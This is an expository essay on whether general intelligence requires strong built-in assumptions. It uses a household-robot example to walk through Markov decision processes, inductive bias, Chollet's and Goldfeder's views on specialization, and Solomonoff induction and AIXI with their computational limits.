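# Must Useful Intelligence Be Narrow? Generality, Built-in Assumptions and the Cost of Learning

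## States, actions, resources and generality

Some artificial intelligence systems do one kind of work, such as playing chess or recognizing faces. Researchers have long hoped for systems that can do many kinds, but they disagree about what such a system must assume about its world in advance. A learner that assumes nothing must allow for every situation its sensors could report, and their number grows exponentially with the number of sensors. In 2008, a contributor to a mailing list on general AI concluded from this that any useful intelligence must be narrow, with strong assumptions about its domain built in. Others argue that one mild assumption, such as a preference for simple explanations, is enough. A third view is that an intelligence can be general across the tasks of this world without being able to handle every mathematically possible world.

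People on all sides use the words "general" and "exponential" in several senses, so it pays to fix the senses before weighing the arguments.

### An agent and its world

Suppose a household robot keeps a kitchen in order. Its control program is an agent, a program whose decisions change its surroundings, called the environment. A state is a complete description of the agent's situation, including where the robot stands, whether the fridge door is open and how much charge the battery holds. The state space is the set of all possible states. Once a minute the robot takes one of four actions: move, pick up or put down, open or shut, or wait. These make up its action space, the set of actions available at each step. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. After each action the robot receives a reward, a number that is usually zero here but is +1 when the kitchen is clean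 in the evening and −1 when food has spoiled.

A Markov decision process ties these pieces together. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (2013), in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, a paper that first appeared in 1995, attach costs to the moves from one state to another and look for the policy that keeps the cost down. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use rewards instead. Their version has five ingredients: the states, the actions, a reward for each pair of state and action, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent's aim is a policy that makes the expected value of

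r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

as large as possible, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The choice of γ matters a good deal. With γ = 0.99, a penalty eight hours away (480 steps, for this robot) counts for less than one per cent of its face value, while with γ = 0.999 it counts for about 62 per cent.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Whoever writes the description of the states must make sure this condition holds. For example, milk spoils after the fridge has been open for some hours, so a description that records that the door is open, but not for how long, fails the condition.

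Suppose the robot leaves the fridge open at nine in the morning and receives the penalty at five in the afternoon, after about 480 more actions, almost none of which contributed to it. Finding which earlier action caused an outcome is the credit assignment problem, which Pignatelli and colleagues trace to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky in 1961. They describe it as learning from a finite amount of experience how much an action influences an outcome, and they acknowledge that the field still lacks an agreed mathematical definition of credit. The problem is hard partly because outcomes can be delayed and partly because many actions have no influence on the outcome, which the robot also has to learn.

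A common approach is to learn a value for each state, meaning the total discounted reward the agent can expect from that state onward. After the milk has spoiled enough times, states with an open fridge door acquire low values. The robot can then lower its rating of the nine o'clock action immediately, based on the state it leads to, instead of waiting until the afternoon. But this method needs a value for every state, so the amount of learning required depends on the number of states.

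### Three growth rates

Suppose the robot has 20 on-off sensors, which detect things such as whether a door is open, the floor is wet or the battery is low. If their readings contain everything that matters, a state is one combination of readings, and there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 states. Each additional sensor doubles the number, so 30 sensors give 1,073,741,824 states. A camera with ten by ten black-or-white pixels, which is too coarse for finding a cup, can produce 2^100 different pictures, or about 10^30. Most of these would never occur in a real kitchen, but a learner without assumptions can't rule them out in advance. Much of the dispute is about how much a learner may assume here.

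The number of cases also grows exponentially with how many past readings the robot must remember. Its sensors may well miss something that matters, such as how long the door has been open, and the robot then has to choose its actions from its history, the record of what it has sensed and done so far. Three successive readings of 20 sensors contain 60 on/off values, so there are 2^60 possible histories, about 10^18. Checking them at a billion a second would take more than 36 years. Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis on whether generally intelligent agents can be made to scale, also counts the actions between the readings. If the robot chooses one of four actions after each of the first two readings, there are 16 times as many histories, or 2^64, about 1.8 × 10^19.

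In Majeed's framework the whole history takes the place of the state. Each history is longer than the one before, so no state ever occurs twice, and a robot that learns by averaging over repeated visits to a state would have nothing to average. It would need some way to treat different histories as alike, and Majeed's thesis is largely about when an agent can do that without losing much.

The number of possible policies grows even faster than the number of state-action pairs. A policy picks one action for every state, so the number of policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. Ten states and four actions give 40 state-action pairs but 4^10 = 1,048,576 policies. The robot with 20 sensors has 4,194,304 state-action pairs, and its number of possible policies has 631,306 digits.

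A Markov decision process can be solved without trying every policy. Dynamic programming is a standard family of methods for doing this when the solver already knows the probabilities. It keeps one value per state and repeatedly recomputes it from the values of the states that can follow. Each sweep goes through every state-action pair once. If the discount factor stays fixed, the total work grows as a polynomial in the number of states and actions. Without that condition, Littman and colleagues report, none of the algorithms specific to these problems was known to run in polynomial time in the worst case.

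Computation that grows polynomially with the number of states, or even just in proportion to it, grows exponentially with the number of sensors and the number of remembered steps. The robot with 20 sensors has about a million values to keep up to date, and a robot with 40 has about 1.1 trillion. Arguments against general intelligence often loosely describe this growth as "exponential in state and action space". Taken literally, that phrase would describe something like a search through all the policies, which takes far more computation and which dynamic programming avoids. The number of actions likewise grows exponentially with the number of joints. A robot with ten joints, each of which can bend, straighten or hold still at every step, has 3^10 = 59,049 actions.

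### What learning consumes

"Cost" is ambiguous too, because learning uses up four different resources.

A learner's data are the observations or steps of experience it takes in. Its sample complexity is how many of these it needs to reach a given quality, such as how many days the robot needs in the kitchen before it stops spoiling the milk. Computation is the number of operations the learner carries out, and memory is the storage it uses as it runs. Program length is the size of the learner's program, including anything the builders wrote into it about kitchens.

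A learner can have plenty of one of these resources but little of another. Someone who knows exactly how a Rubik's cube turns needs no more data to solve it, but the cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 positions, so finding a solution still takes computation. In medicine, data is often the scarce resource. As Majeed points out, nobody can put large numbers of cancer patients at risk to collect data on experimental drugs, but a sufficiently accurate model of the body might let a planning program rule out many dangerous trials beforehand.

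Program length can be traded against the other resources. A program that tries every policy for the household robot in turn would fit on a page but would never finish. If a builder already knew the right action in all 1,048,576 states, the program could store them at two bits each, in 256 kilobytes. The robot would then need no data and almost no computation, because all the work would have gone into finding those actions beforehand.

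Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it with resources that grow polynomially, rather than exponentially, with the size of the problem. This definition doesn't specify which resource or which measure of size, so a problem can be tractable in data but intractable in computation. With dynamic programming, a problem can also be tractable in the number of states but intractable in the number of sensors.

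### How general is general?

The widest possible scope is all functions, meaning every way of assigning outcomes to situations, including ways with no pattern. For the robot, this would include kitchens where the effect of opening the fridge varies arbitrarily with each combination of sensor readings.

A smaller scope is all computable environments, those whose behaviour some computer program could reproduce. An intelligence that performs well in all of them is universal. With 20 sensors and a fixed number of steps, the restriction to computable environments excludes nothing, because a program can always contain a finite table of what happens. The restriction does exclude environments when the interaction has no end, because there are more possible infinite sequences of events than programs to generate them, so most sequences have no program. Even when an environment is computable, the ideal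 agent for it may not be. Majeed notes that even a generally intelligent agent can solve only computable problems, and that the existing theoretical designs for such agents are usually either incomputable or intractable.

The next scope is the set of tasks that arise in this world. A general intelligence in this sense performs well, or learns to, on a wide range of them. They include working in a kitchen, protein folding and navigating a dark cave as a bat does, but not acting in a world whose laws change at random every minute. If physics is computable, as many people assume, this scope falls within that of computable environments and is presumably a very small part of it.

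The smallest scope is the tasks humans do. Majeed's description of artificial general intelligence comes close to this scope. It describes an agent that replicates human intelligence in almost every domain of interest, with virtually no retraining or adjustment between domains. Generality over human tasks is less demanding than generality over all of this world's tasks, since no human does some of those well.

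A system is narrow if its assumptions limit it to a restricted set of tasks, and anyone who calls a system narrow should say how restricted that set is. A face recognizer that relies on the layout of the human face is very narrow, because it may be useless for anything else. An agent limited to the tasks of this world is narrow only compared with a universal one. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts about a system and still disagree about whether to call it narrow.

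The parts of a general system need not all be general themselves. Majeed considers an agent that is only a scheduler, which recognizes the task at hand and passes it to the best of many specialists, and holds that one should judge the complete system. On this view, a household robot made of a cooking program, a cleaning program and a switch between them would be as general as the behavior of the whole robot.

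### Why a learner needs a bias

However wide its scope, a learner has to generalize beyond what it has observed, and something other than the observations must determine how. Inductive bias is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", except consistency with the observed cases. The definition goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, and Gordon and desJardins quote his wording in a later survey of how learning systems select their biases. In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, Mitchell (1980) argued that a learner without any bias could not classify any new case.

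We can see why from a table with four rows. Suppose the robot has to learn when to run the vacuum cleaner, and only two of its sensors are relevant. The householder has shown it the right answer in three of the four possible cases.

| Floor dirty? | Someone asleep? | Run the vacuum cleaner? |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | no |
| no | yes | no |
| yes | no | yes |
| yes | yes | not yet seen |

There are 2^4 = 16 ways to fill in the last column, so the robot starts with 16 hypotheses. Each observed row eliminates half of those that remain, leaving two after three rows. One is "vacuum when the floor is dirty", and the other is "vacuum when the floor is dirty and nobody is asleep". Both fit everything the robot has seen, but they give opposite answers for the missing row. A robot that keeps every consistent hypothesis and has no other basis for choosing can't answer, and a vote between the two would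 tie.

The tie occurs with any number of sensors. With n on/off sensors there are 2^n rows, and after m different rows have been seen, 2^(2^n − m) hypotheses remain. For any unseen row, exactly half of these predict yes. A robot with 20 sensors that had learned the right answer in 1,048,575 states would still face an even split over the last one. More computation would not break the tie, and more data would break it only by including the missing row, in which case the robot would be remembering the answer rather than generalizing.

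The robot would vacuum if it preferred short rules, but not if it preferred to leave sleepers undisturbed. Which preference serves it better depends on the household, and the three observed rows contain no further information about that.

Biases also differ in whether data can overturn them. A hard bias rules out some possibilities, and no amount of data can restore them. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) observed in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* that a fixed language for describing concepts may make a new concept impossible to describe and therefore to learn. A robot whose rules could each mention only one sensor, for example, would never learn to clean dirty floors without disturbing the sleeper. A soft bias makes some possibilities less likely, but enough data can overturn it. A robot that merely preferred one-sensor rules could give up the simpler rule after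 the householder had switched the vacuum cleaner off a few times.

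## The view that every useful intelligence must be narrow

In late April 2008, Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), wrote to an AGI mailing list that truly general AI would require infinite processing power. He added that nobody yet knew how much generality a finite amount could provide. Another participant replied that the need for infinite resources was a trivial limit, and that the important one was that an intelligence must be narrow in some sense to be useful at all, because every useful algorithm has strong assumptions about the world built deep into it.

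### The argument from exponential cost

The reply was informal, but we can set it out as five premises, each marked here as mathematical or empirical.

1. An intelligence is useful only if the resources it consumes do not grow exponentially. (A definition.)
2. A truly general learner has to treat every pixel and every detail of the past as possibly relevant, so the number of states it faces grows exponentially with its sensors and with the steps it remembers. (Mathematical, given this meaning of "truly general".)
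3. To find out which action in which state produced an outcome, such a learner has to explore every combination of state and action. (Mathematical if the states have nothing in common; whether they do in this world is empirical.)
4. Only built-in assumptions about the world avoid that cost. (Mathematical if any assumption will do; empirical if the assumptions have to be strong and specific to a domain.)
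5. Experience cannot overcome these assumptions, so they permanently limit what the learner can learn. (Mathematical for hard biases; whether a useful learner needs hard biases is a further question.)

The counting in premise 2 is sound. The writer also anticipated the suggestion that an agent could describe its surroundings in words instead of pixels, and answered that even a kitchen would take pages to describe: the door is open, there are two windows and three cupboards, a fly is on the right window. Each such fact doubles the number of states, as a sensor does.

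Under premise 3, the learning time becomes absurd. At one action a minute, the household robot with 20 sensors needs eight years to try each of its 4.2 million combinations once, even if it could jump straight from any state to any other. With 30 sensors, it needs more than 8,000 years. If the robot can't learn anything about one state from another, it has to try every combination, because any one it skips might be the one that matters.

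Real kitchens are more regular than that. Opening the fridge has the same effect whether or not a fly is on the window, and a robot that knows this doesn't need to test both cases. How much such regularities save is an empirical question, and people on these lists disagreed about it. One message in *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)* concedes that computer scientist Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent implies an exponential demand for resources, but guesses that the exponent is small enough in practice for human-level AI to run on silicon.

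Premise 4 combines two claims. A learner certainly needs some assumption, as the vacuum-cleaner table showed, but it's less clear that the assumption has to be about kitchens. Suppose a builder tells the robot which five of its 30 sensors are relevant to spoiled milk. The robot then has 2^5 × 4 = 128 combinations to try, which takes a little over two hours. If the builder says only that five sensors matter, but not which five, the robot has to compare 142,506 small tables, one for each way to choose five sensors out of 30. That is a lot of work, but far less than filling in one table with a billion rows. This second assumption isn't specific to milk or kitchens, and would work as well in a warehouse. The conclusion that useful intelligence must be narrow depends on learners needing assumptions more like the first one.

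Premise 4 accurately described practice in 2008. In December of that year, *Feature Markov Decision Processes* (Hutter, 2008) described extracting the right states from raw observations as still an art that human designers performed. The designers were supplying the assumptions, but that doesn't show that a program couldn't supply them.

The writer cared most about premise 5. If time and memory were the only limits, a learner with enough of both might be able to solve any solvable problem. A hard bias rules this out. Because a soft bias would not, the argument depends on whether a soft bias can make learning efficient enough. The writer thought it could not, and argued that even a program that can rewrite itself starts with fixed rules about which rewrites to consider.

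### Human beings as specialists

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that human intelligence isn't general in any meaningful way, even though one person can learn to cook, program and fly aircraft. On their account, evolution tuned people for survival in the physical world, so we find walking easy and chess hard. For computers, chess is much easier than walking, a contrast known as Moravec's paradox. They argue that we feel general because we can't perceive our own blind spots.

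Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. Programmers can now, without much difficulty, write a program that plays far better than he does. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans as a species are bad at it.

The chess example proves less than Goldfeder and colleagues intend. It shows that human adaptation can stop well below a level that takes little computation to reach. But chess played no part in human evolution, and a child can learn to play it in an afternoon. If generality means the range of tasks a learner can pick up, chess is evidence for human generality. It is evidence against human generality only if generality also requires performance near the best that any system could achieve. Goldfeder and colleagues do require this, since they argue that people cannot adapt "at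 a high level" to tasks far from those evolution selected for.

*On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes a better example from LeCun. He imagines cutting the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres, and inserting a device that shuffles them into a random order that then stays fixed. LeCun is confident that the visual cortex would never learn to see as well as a normal one, even if the operation took place in infancy, because its connections are largely local and so depend on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture.

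The shuffle destroys no information. A learner with no assumptions about which pixels belong together would do equally well before and after it, though presumably badly both times. The brain does well in the ordinary case because it relies on an assumption that fails in the shuffled one. This is the trade-off described in the 2008 argument. But LeCun's example is a thought experiment, and he claimed only that vision would be worse. He left open how much of the damage a lifetime of practice could repair, and therefore how fixed the bias is.

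Machines could be general even if humans are specialists. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on the limits of AI control, accepts LeCun's premise about humans but draws the opposite conclusion about AI. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. Humans fail this test because specialized programs already do things that no unaided person can, such as recovering a password from the sound of typing or estimating someone's age from a photograph of the retina. An AGI, as he defines it, would combine all such abilities. Ruling out such a system requires an argument about learners in general, which evidence about humans alone can't provide.

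### Finite energy and endless tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system with finite energy will perform better if it spends that energy on a finite set of tasks than if it spreads it over infinitely many, because in the second case the share for each task approaches zero. They object to any definition of AGI that covers everything computable. They include the 2007 definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who measure intelligence by an agent's ability to achieve goals across all computable environments.

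The argument assumes that tasks share nothing, so learning one doesn't help with another. Suppose a system has 1,000 units of energy and each task takes 10 units to learn from scratch. It can then learn 100 tasks. If it instead uses 500 units to learn skills that every task draws on, such as tracking objects or understanding speech, and each task then takes one more unit, it can learn 500 tasks. It still can't learn infinitely many if each takes some minimum amount of energy, so the objection to covering everything computable holds. But we can't use the argument to work out how many of this world's tasks one system could learn, because that depends on how much those tasks have in common.

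This view also assumes that the system learns every task in advance. A system that learns tasks as they arise uses no resources on tasks it never encounters.

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the no free lunch theorems, the difficulty of planning in the worst case, and the success of specialist programs such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. They borrow an observation from ecology that a generalist organism carries traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them. Even if we grant all of this, it supports a different claim from that of the 2008 mailing-list writer, who held that a learner without strong assumptions would be useless because the resources it needed would explode. The ecological comparison implies only that some specialist will do better at any given task. A system could be second best at a thousand tasks and still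 be extremely useful, and Goldfeder and colleagues say explicitly that none of their reasoning makes generality bad.

Goldfeder and colleagues also disagree with the 2008 writer about where specialization comes from. The 2008 writer thought that giving an agent predefined knowledge of its domain was the only way to keep the resources needed for learning from growing exponentially. Goldfeder and colleagues accept the computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 observation, which he called the bitter lesson, that methods which improve with more computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a domain. They expect that as computing power grows, engineers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a program that predicts how they fold, but the program will still gain from working on proteins alone. On this view, a system is specialized because it uses its resources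 on one domain, and nobody has to write a theory of proteins into it.

The two still agree that a useful learner can't treat every pixel as important. "Pixels are not state," Goldfeder and colleagues write, meaning that a system should predict a compact description of a scene instead of every pixel. They want the system to learn that description through self-supervised learning, in which the training tasks are made from unlabelled data. For instance, a program can hide part of a picture and learn to predict the missing part from the rest. They add that fast adaptation calls for "a model with strong assumptions about the world", but they expect the system to learn many of those assumptions from data.

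### Speed of adaptation as a goal

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to give up AGI as its goal. They argue that a definition of the goal must be feasible, consistent and measurable, and that the popular ones fail. Universal intelligence is infeasible, according to the energy argument. Definitions based on human abilities are inconsistent because they equate generality with the range of tasks humans can do. OpenAI's definition, a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, would require testing against a list of tasks that keeps growing.

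In place of AGI, they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such a system could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They leave "useful" undefined, but note that it could be defined by economic value or social agreement. They measure success by how quickly a system acquires new skills.

This target is remarkably wide for people who reject generality. A system that met it could learn more kinds of work than any human being. Yet Goldfeder and colleagues also insist that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the AI that folds our laundry. The two statements are compatible if one broad learning method produces separate narrow specialists, such as one for proteins and another for laundry. Goldfeder and colleagues also allow for systems composed of many specialized modules. If we judge the complete system, as Majeed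 proposes, such a collection could be as general as anything critics of generality have in mind.

Learning speed is also an ambiguous measure. A system's rank may depend on whether we count data or computation. A system that already had most of a skill would appear to learn it very fast, so a fair comparison must account for what each system started with.

### Chollet on priors and scope

François Chollet, an AI researcher, built that correction into his definition, which Goldfeder and colleagues regard as the closest to their own. He had come to the subject by criticizing the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay, which circulated under titles containing "impossibility" and "implausibility". Lifeboat Foundation's *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity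 would also be better at designing machines, and that its successors would far surpass human intelligence.

Chollet objected that intelligence is situational and that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to a summary reproduced in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he described the brain as one piece of a larger system that includes the body, the environment, other people and culture, and he considered the environment the present bottleneck. If so, improving the brain alone would achieve much less than Good supposed. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2018), Chollet also argues that human intelligence needs built-in conceptions of having hands that can grab, a mouth that can suck, and eyes on a moving head to begin taking control of the body.

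These claims can be true even if intelligence has large effects. Chollet complained that believers in an explosion treat intelligence as a superpower over the environment. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, counters that this describes humans well from a chimpanzee's point of view. Human brains have many built-in assumptions about bodies, yet humans have remade much of the planet.

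In 2019 Chollet defined a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skills over some scope of tasks, taking into account its priors (what it had built in at the start), its experience and the difficulty of the generalization. Skill alone does not measure intelligence under this definition, because a builder can increase skill by adding priors or data. Suppose two programs with equal priors reach the same strength at chess, one after ten million practice games and the other after ten thousand. The second counts as more intelligent over that scope. But if its builders had given it a library of openings and endgames, its advantage would shrink or vanish.

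The definition makes intelligence relative to a scope, and Chollet distinguished several. In a narrow scope, a system handles variations within one task, and in a broader one, it handles surprises across a family of related tasks. A still broader scope covers all tasks within human experience. Chollet called this "generality", while admitting that it is general only in a limited sense. He used "universality" for the even broader scope of any task that a system could practically tackle in our universe, though this is smaller than the scope of computable environments used by Legg and Hutter.

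His evidence that humans fall short of this wider scope includes an experiment that Yampolskiy also quotes. People are fairly good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going next to the farthest point. The map and the number of possible routes are the same in both tasks, so people seem to have useful priors for one goal and not for the other. This is better evidence than the chess example, because a general shortage of computing power can't explain why performance drops when only the goal changes.

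### Four meanings of "narrow"

A robot that could learn any household or office job in a week, but could never learn to see through a camera with scrambled pixels, would not be narrow in the ordinary sense. Alignment Forum's *artificial general intelligence* reserves "narrow AI" for systems without the flexible learning ability to take on entirely new domains, and this robot could take on a new one every week. The Kurzweil Library's *Essentials of general intelligence*, an essay by the AGI proponent Peter Voss, likewise identifies a general system by its ability to acquire skills rather than by how many it has.

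Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, uses "narrow" to describe a way of designing products. In *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, he recommends specialized tools built for particular problems, so he would probably count the robot among the one-size-fits-all systems he distrusts. He cites a finding that 95 per cent of companies with AI pilot projects saw little or no return. That finding is a reason for caution about what to sell or buy, but it has no bearing on what a learner could in principle master.

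Goldfeder and colleagues would call the robot specialized, because it can learn only a small fraction of all possible tasks, and would admire it for learning them quickly. Chollet would agree that the fraction is small but would call the robot general within a human scope. They agree on the facts about the robot, but Goldfeder and colleagues regard "general in a limited sense" as a contradiction in terms. They argue that the wording matters because a field's name for its goal affects what its researchers try to build.

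By the 2008 mailing-list writer's definition, the robot is narrow because it contains an assumption about pixels that no experience can remove, and it would remain narrow however many jobs it learned. But the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together contains no information about households or offices. If assumptions this weak can make learning efficient enough, a learner could be narrow in the writer's sense and still have nearly everything that people hoped for from general intelligence.

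## The view that a preference for simplicity is assumption enough

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff worked out what a learner could do if it assumed only that some computable rule generates whatever it observes, and that shorter rules are likelier than longer ones. The resulting theory is known as universal induction. Its defenders hold that a general intelligence needs no other built-in assumption about the world.

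### Weighing rules by their length

Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), which Hutter supervised, illustrates the idea with the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7. Most people expect 9 next, because these are the odd numbers. But the formula 2n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) fits the same four numbers and gives 33. As with the vacuum-cleaner table, both rules fit the data, and people choose the odd numbers because that rule is simpler. The theory therefore needs a measure of simplicity.

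This view measures an object's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that outputs the object. In C, a program that prints 1s forever takes 28 characters. Legg estimates that a program for the digits of π would be at least ten times as long, so the digits of π are the more complex sequence.

Now suppose someone writes programs by flipping a coin for each bit. Any particular program of length ℓ comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves its chances. Solomonoff's prior for a string x is the probability that a random program prints something beginning with x:

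M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x

A closely related version, which Leonid Levin helped develop in the 1970s, also includes rules that involve chance and gives each rule the weight 2^(−K), where K is the rule's complexity. Legg reports that the two versions agree to within a constant factor.

To see how this produces predictions, suppose a sensor has reported 01010101, and consider three of the infinitely many rules. The program lengths are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

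| Rule | Length | Weight at the start | Weight after 01010101 | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a fair coin | 3 bits | 512/4096 | 2/4096 | 0 or 1 |
| Alternate 0 and 1 | 5 bits | 128/4096 | 128/4096 | 0 |
| Alternate for eight bits, then print only 1s | 12 bits | 1/4096 | 1/4096 | 1 |

The coin starts with four times the weight of the alternating rule. But it had only a 1 in 256 chance of producing these eight bits, so its weight is divided by 256, while the other two rules fit perfectly and keep theirs. Out of 131 parts of the remaining weight, the alternating rule now has 128, the coin has 2 and the third rule has 1. The alternating rule predicts a 0, and the coin gives a 0 half the time, so the probability of a 0 is 129/131, or about 98.5 per cent.

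If the ninth bit is still a 1, the alternating rule is eliminated, and the coin and the 12-bit rule have equal weights. No computable rule starts with a weight of zero, so the preference for short rules is a soft bias.

Giving every hypothesis the same weight makes the result depend on how one lists the hypotheses, so it is less impartial than it may seem. Legg's example is a coin that may be fair or biased. The fair coin gets a weight of one third if the list is "favours heads", "favours tails" and "fair", but one half if the list is "biased" and "fair". Simplicity weights are less sensitive to such choices, because a short translation from one description to another adds only a few bits.

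### How many mistakes the learner makes

In 1978 Solomonoff proved a bound on the errors of this predictor. At each step, take the difference between the predicted probability of a 0 and its true probability, and square it. Then add up the expected squares over the whole sequence. If the true source has complexity K, the total is at most

(ln 2)/2 × K, or about 0.35 × K.

For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total squared error is at most about 347, however long the sequence. The average over a million steps would therefore be less than 0.00035.

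The proof uses the starting weight, 2^(−K), that the mixture gives the true source. Because of this weight, the mixture gives any string at least 2^(−K) times the string's true probability. The total squared error is at most half the expected natural logarithm of the ratio between the true probability and the mixture's probability. That logarithm can't exceed K × ln 2, which gives the bound.

For sequences without randomness, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a simpler bound of K wrong guesses. Each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The true program starts with 2^(−K) of the weight and never loses any, so the remaining weight can halve at most K times.

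The household robot has 30 sensors, of which only five are relevant to spoiled milk. Naming the five takes 18 bits, and a table for their 32 combinations takes another 32. The robot would therefore make at most 50 mistakes, plus a fixed number, perhaps a few hundred, for the bits needed to describe this kind of table. That is far fewer than the billion rows of the full table. The builder doesn't have to say which sensors matter, or even that only a few do.

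This contradicts the 2008 mailing-list writer's claim that learning requires exponential resources without strong assumptions about the domain, at least for the data needed to make predictions. But the reduction in data depends on the world having short descriptions, and whether it does is an empirical question.

The choice of programming language makes little difference to these bounds. One general-purpose language can run programs written in another by using a translator, so switching languages adds at most the translator's length to the complexity of anything. With a 200-bit translator, the mistake bound rises by at most 200, however long the predictor runs.

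### From predicting to acting

Solomonoff's learner only observes, and its predictions don't change what comes next, so a mistake has no lasting consequences. Legg gives the examples of predicting the movement of the planets, or the stock market if one isn't rich enough to influence it. A robot that spills the milk, however, changes the situation it has to deal with next.

In the late 1990s Hutter extended the theory to agents that act. His ideal agent, AIXI, considers every computable environment that could have produced its history, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. It then looks ahead through every possible sequence of actions and responses, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) says that AIXI assumes only that the environment follows a computable probability distribution. He claims to have strong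 arguments that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible".

Legg and Hutter's 2007 measure of intelligence uses the same weighting. The score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = the sum over all computable environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where V(π, μ) is the expected reward of the policy in that environment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. By construction, no agent scores higher than AIXI if the agent and the measure use the same programming language.

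The guarantees for action are weaker than those for prediction. Legg describes an environment with two unmarked doors. One leads to permanent reward and the other to none, and the agent cannot go back. A second environment is identical except that the doors are swapped. No agent can be sure of choosing correctly in both, so no agent can perform optimally in every computable environment.

Hutter proved that if some agent can learn to act optimally throughout a class of environments, a version of AIXI restricted to that class will learn to do so too. The theorem puts no limit on how long this takes. Legg notes that learning to act can take exponentially more trials than learning to predict, as when an agent must find which of many buttons gives a reward.

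### The cost of computing the ideal

Neither Solomonoff's predictor nor AIXI can run on any computer. Finding the shortest program that prints a string requires knowing what all the shorter programs eventually do. Some of them may still be running, and no general method can tell which will ever stop. A search can keep finding shorter programs, but it can't in general prove that it has found the shortest.

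Hutter therefore designed a version called AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits and gives each at most t computing steps per action. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, his original paper on AIXI, he wrote that the ideal would be an agent that needs only t steps and is at least as intelligent as any other agent with that limit. He thought the most one could realistically hope for was an agent that needs a constant multiple of t steps. For AIXItl, that constant is 2^l.

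With l = 100, that constant is about 1.3 × 10^30. Even if each program needed only one step, a computer running 10^18 steps a second would take about 40,000 years to choose an action. A 100-bit program is also very short. The C program that prints 1s forever takes 224 bits at eight bits per character, although a more compact language would shorten it.

Levin search, a method for problems whose solutions are easy to check, can be similarly slow. Solving a Rubik's cube is one such problem, since anyone can quickly test a proposed list of moves. Hutter (2002) explains in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* that Levin search runs all programs in parallel, gives a program of length ℓ a share 2^(−ℓ) of the computing time, and stops when one of them produces a solution that passes the test. If a 100-bit program could solve the cube in one second, including the check,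 Levin search might need 10^30 seconds.

Hutter's own algorithm avoids this multiplication. It searches for proofs that a program solves the problem within a certain time, and spends most of its time running the fastest program it has found so far. It takes at most five times as long as the fastest program with such a proof, plus a fixed delay and the time needed to compute the time bounds. But the delay grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Hutter calls his bounds on the constants involved "tremendous", and for a proof of 1,000 bits the delay exceeds 10^300 steps.

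A learner with a simplicity prior can therefore learn from very little data, but every known way of using the full prior takes an exponential amount of computation. Goertzel (2002) wrote in a message to an AGI mailing list that AIXItl was no way to build a real system, because it in effect tries every possible program before settling on the best one. But he argued that if intelligence means maximizing some function of behaviour, Hutter's work shows that creating AGI is basically a problem of using time and memory efficiently. The 2008 writer could have accepted this argument and replied that he doubted a general learner could be efficient.

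### The blind spot of every computable predictor

A shorter, computable theory might still come close to Solomonoff's ideal. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg investigated this possibility under generous conditions. The predictor has unlimited data, memory and computing time, and it counts as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

Even so, every computable predictor fails on some sequence. In one such sequence, each bit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the earlier bits, so the predictor is wrong every time. A predictor that always guesses 0 receives 1111…, and one that starts with 0 and then repeats the last bit it saw receives 1010…. The program that generates the sequence consists of the predictor plus a few instructions for flipping its output, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor.

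A predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of about n or more. If it were much simpler, the sequence it cannot learn would be among those it is supposed to learn. Solomonoff's predictor avoids this limit only because it is uncomputable, so no program can run it and output the opposite of each guess. Legg also proved that predictors only slightly more complex than n exist. But beyond some level of complexity, which he puts at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of language and axioms, nobody can prove that a particular program is one of them.

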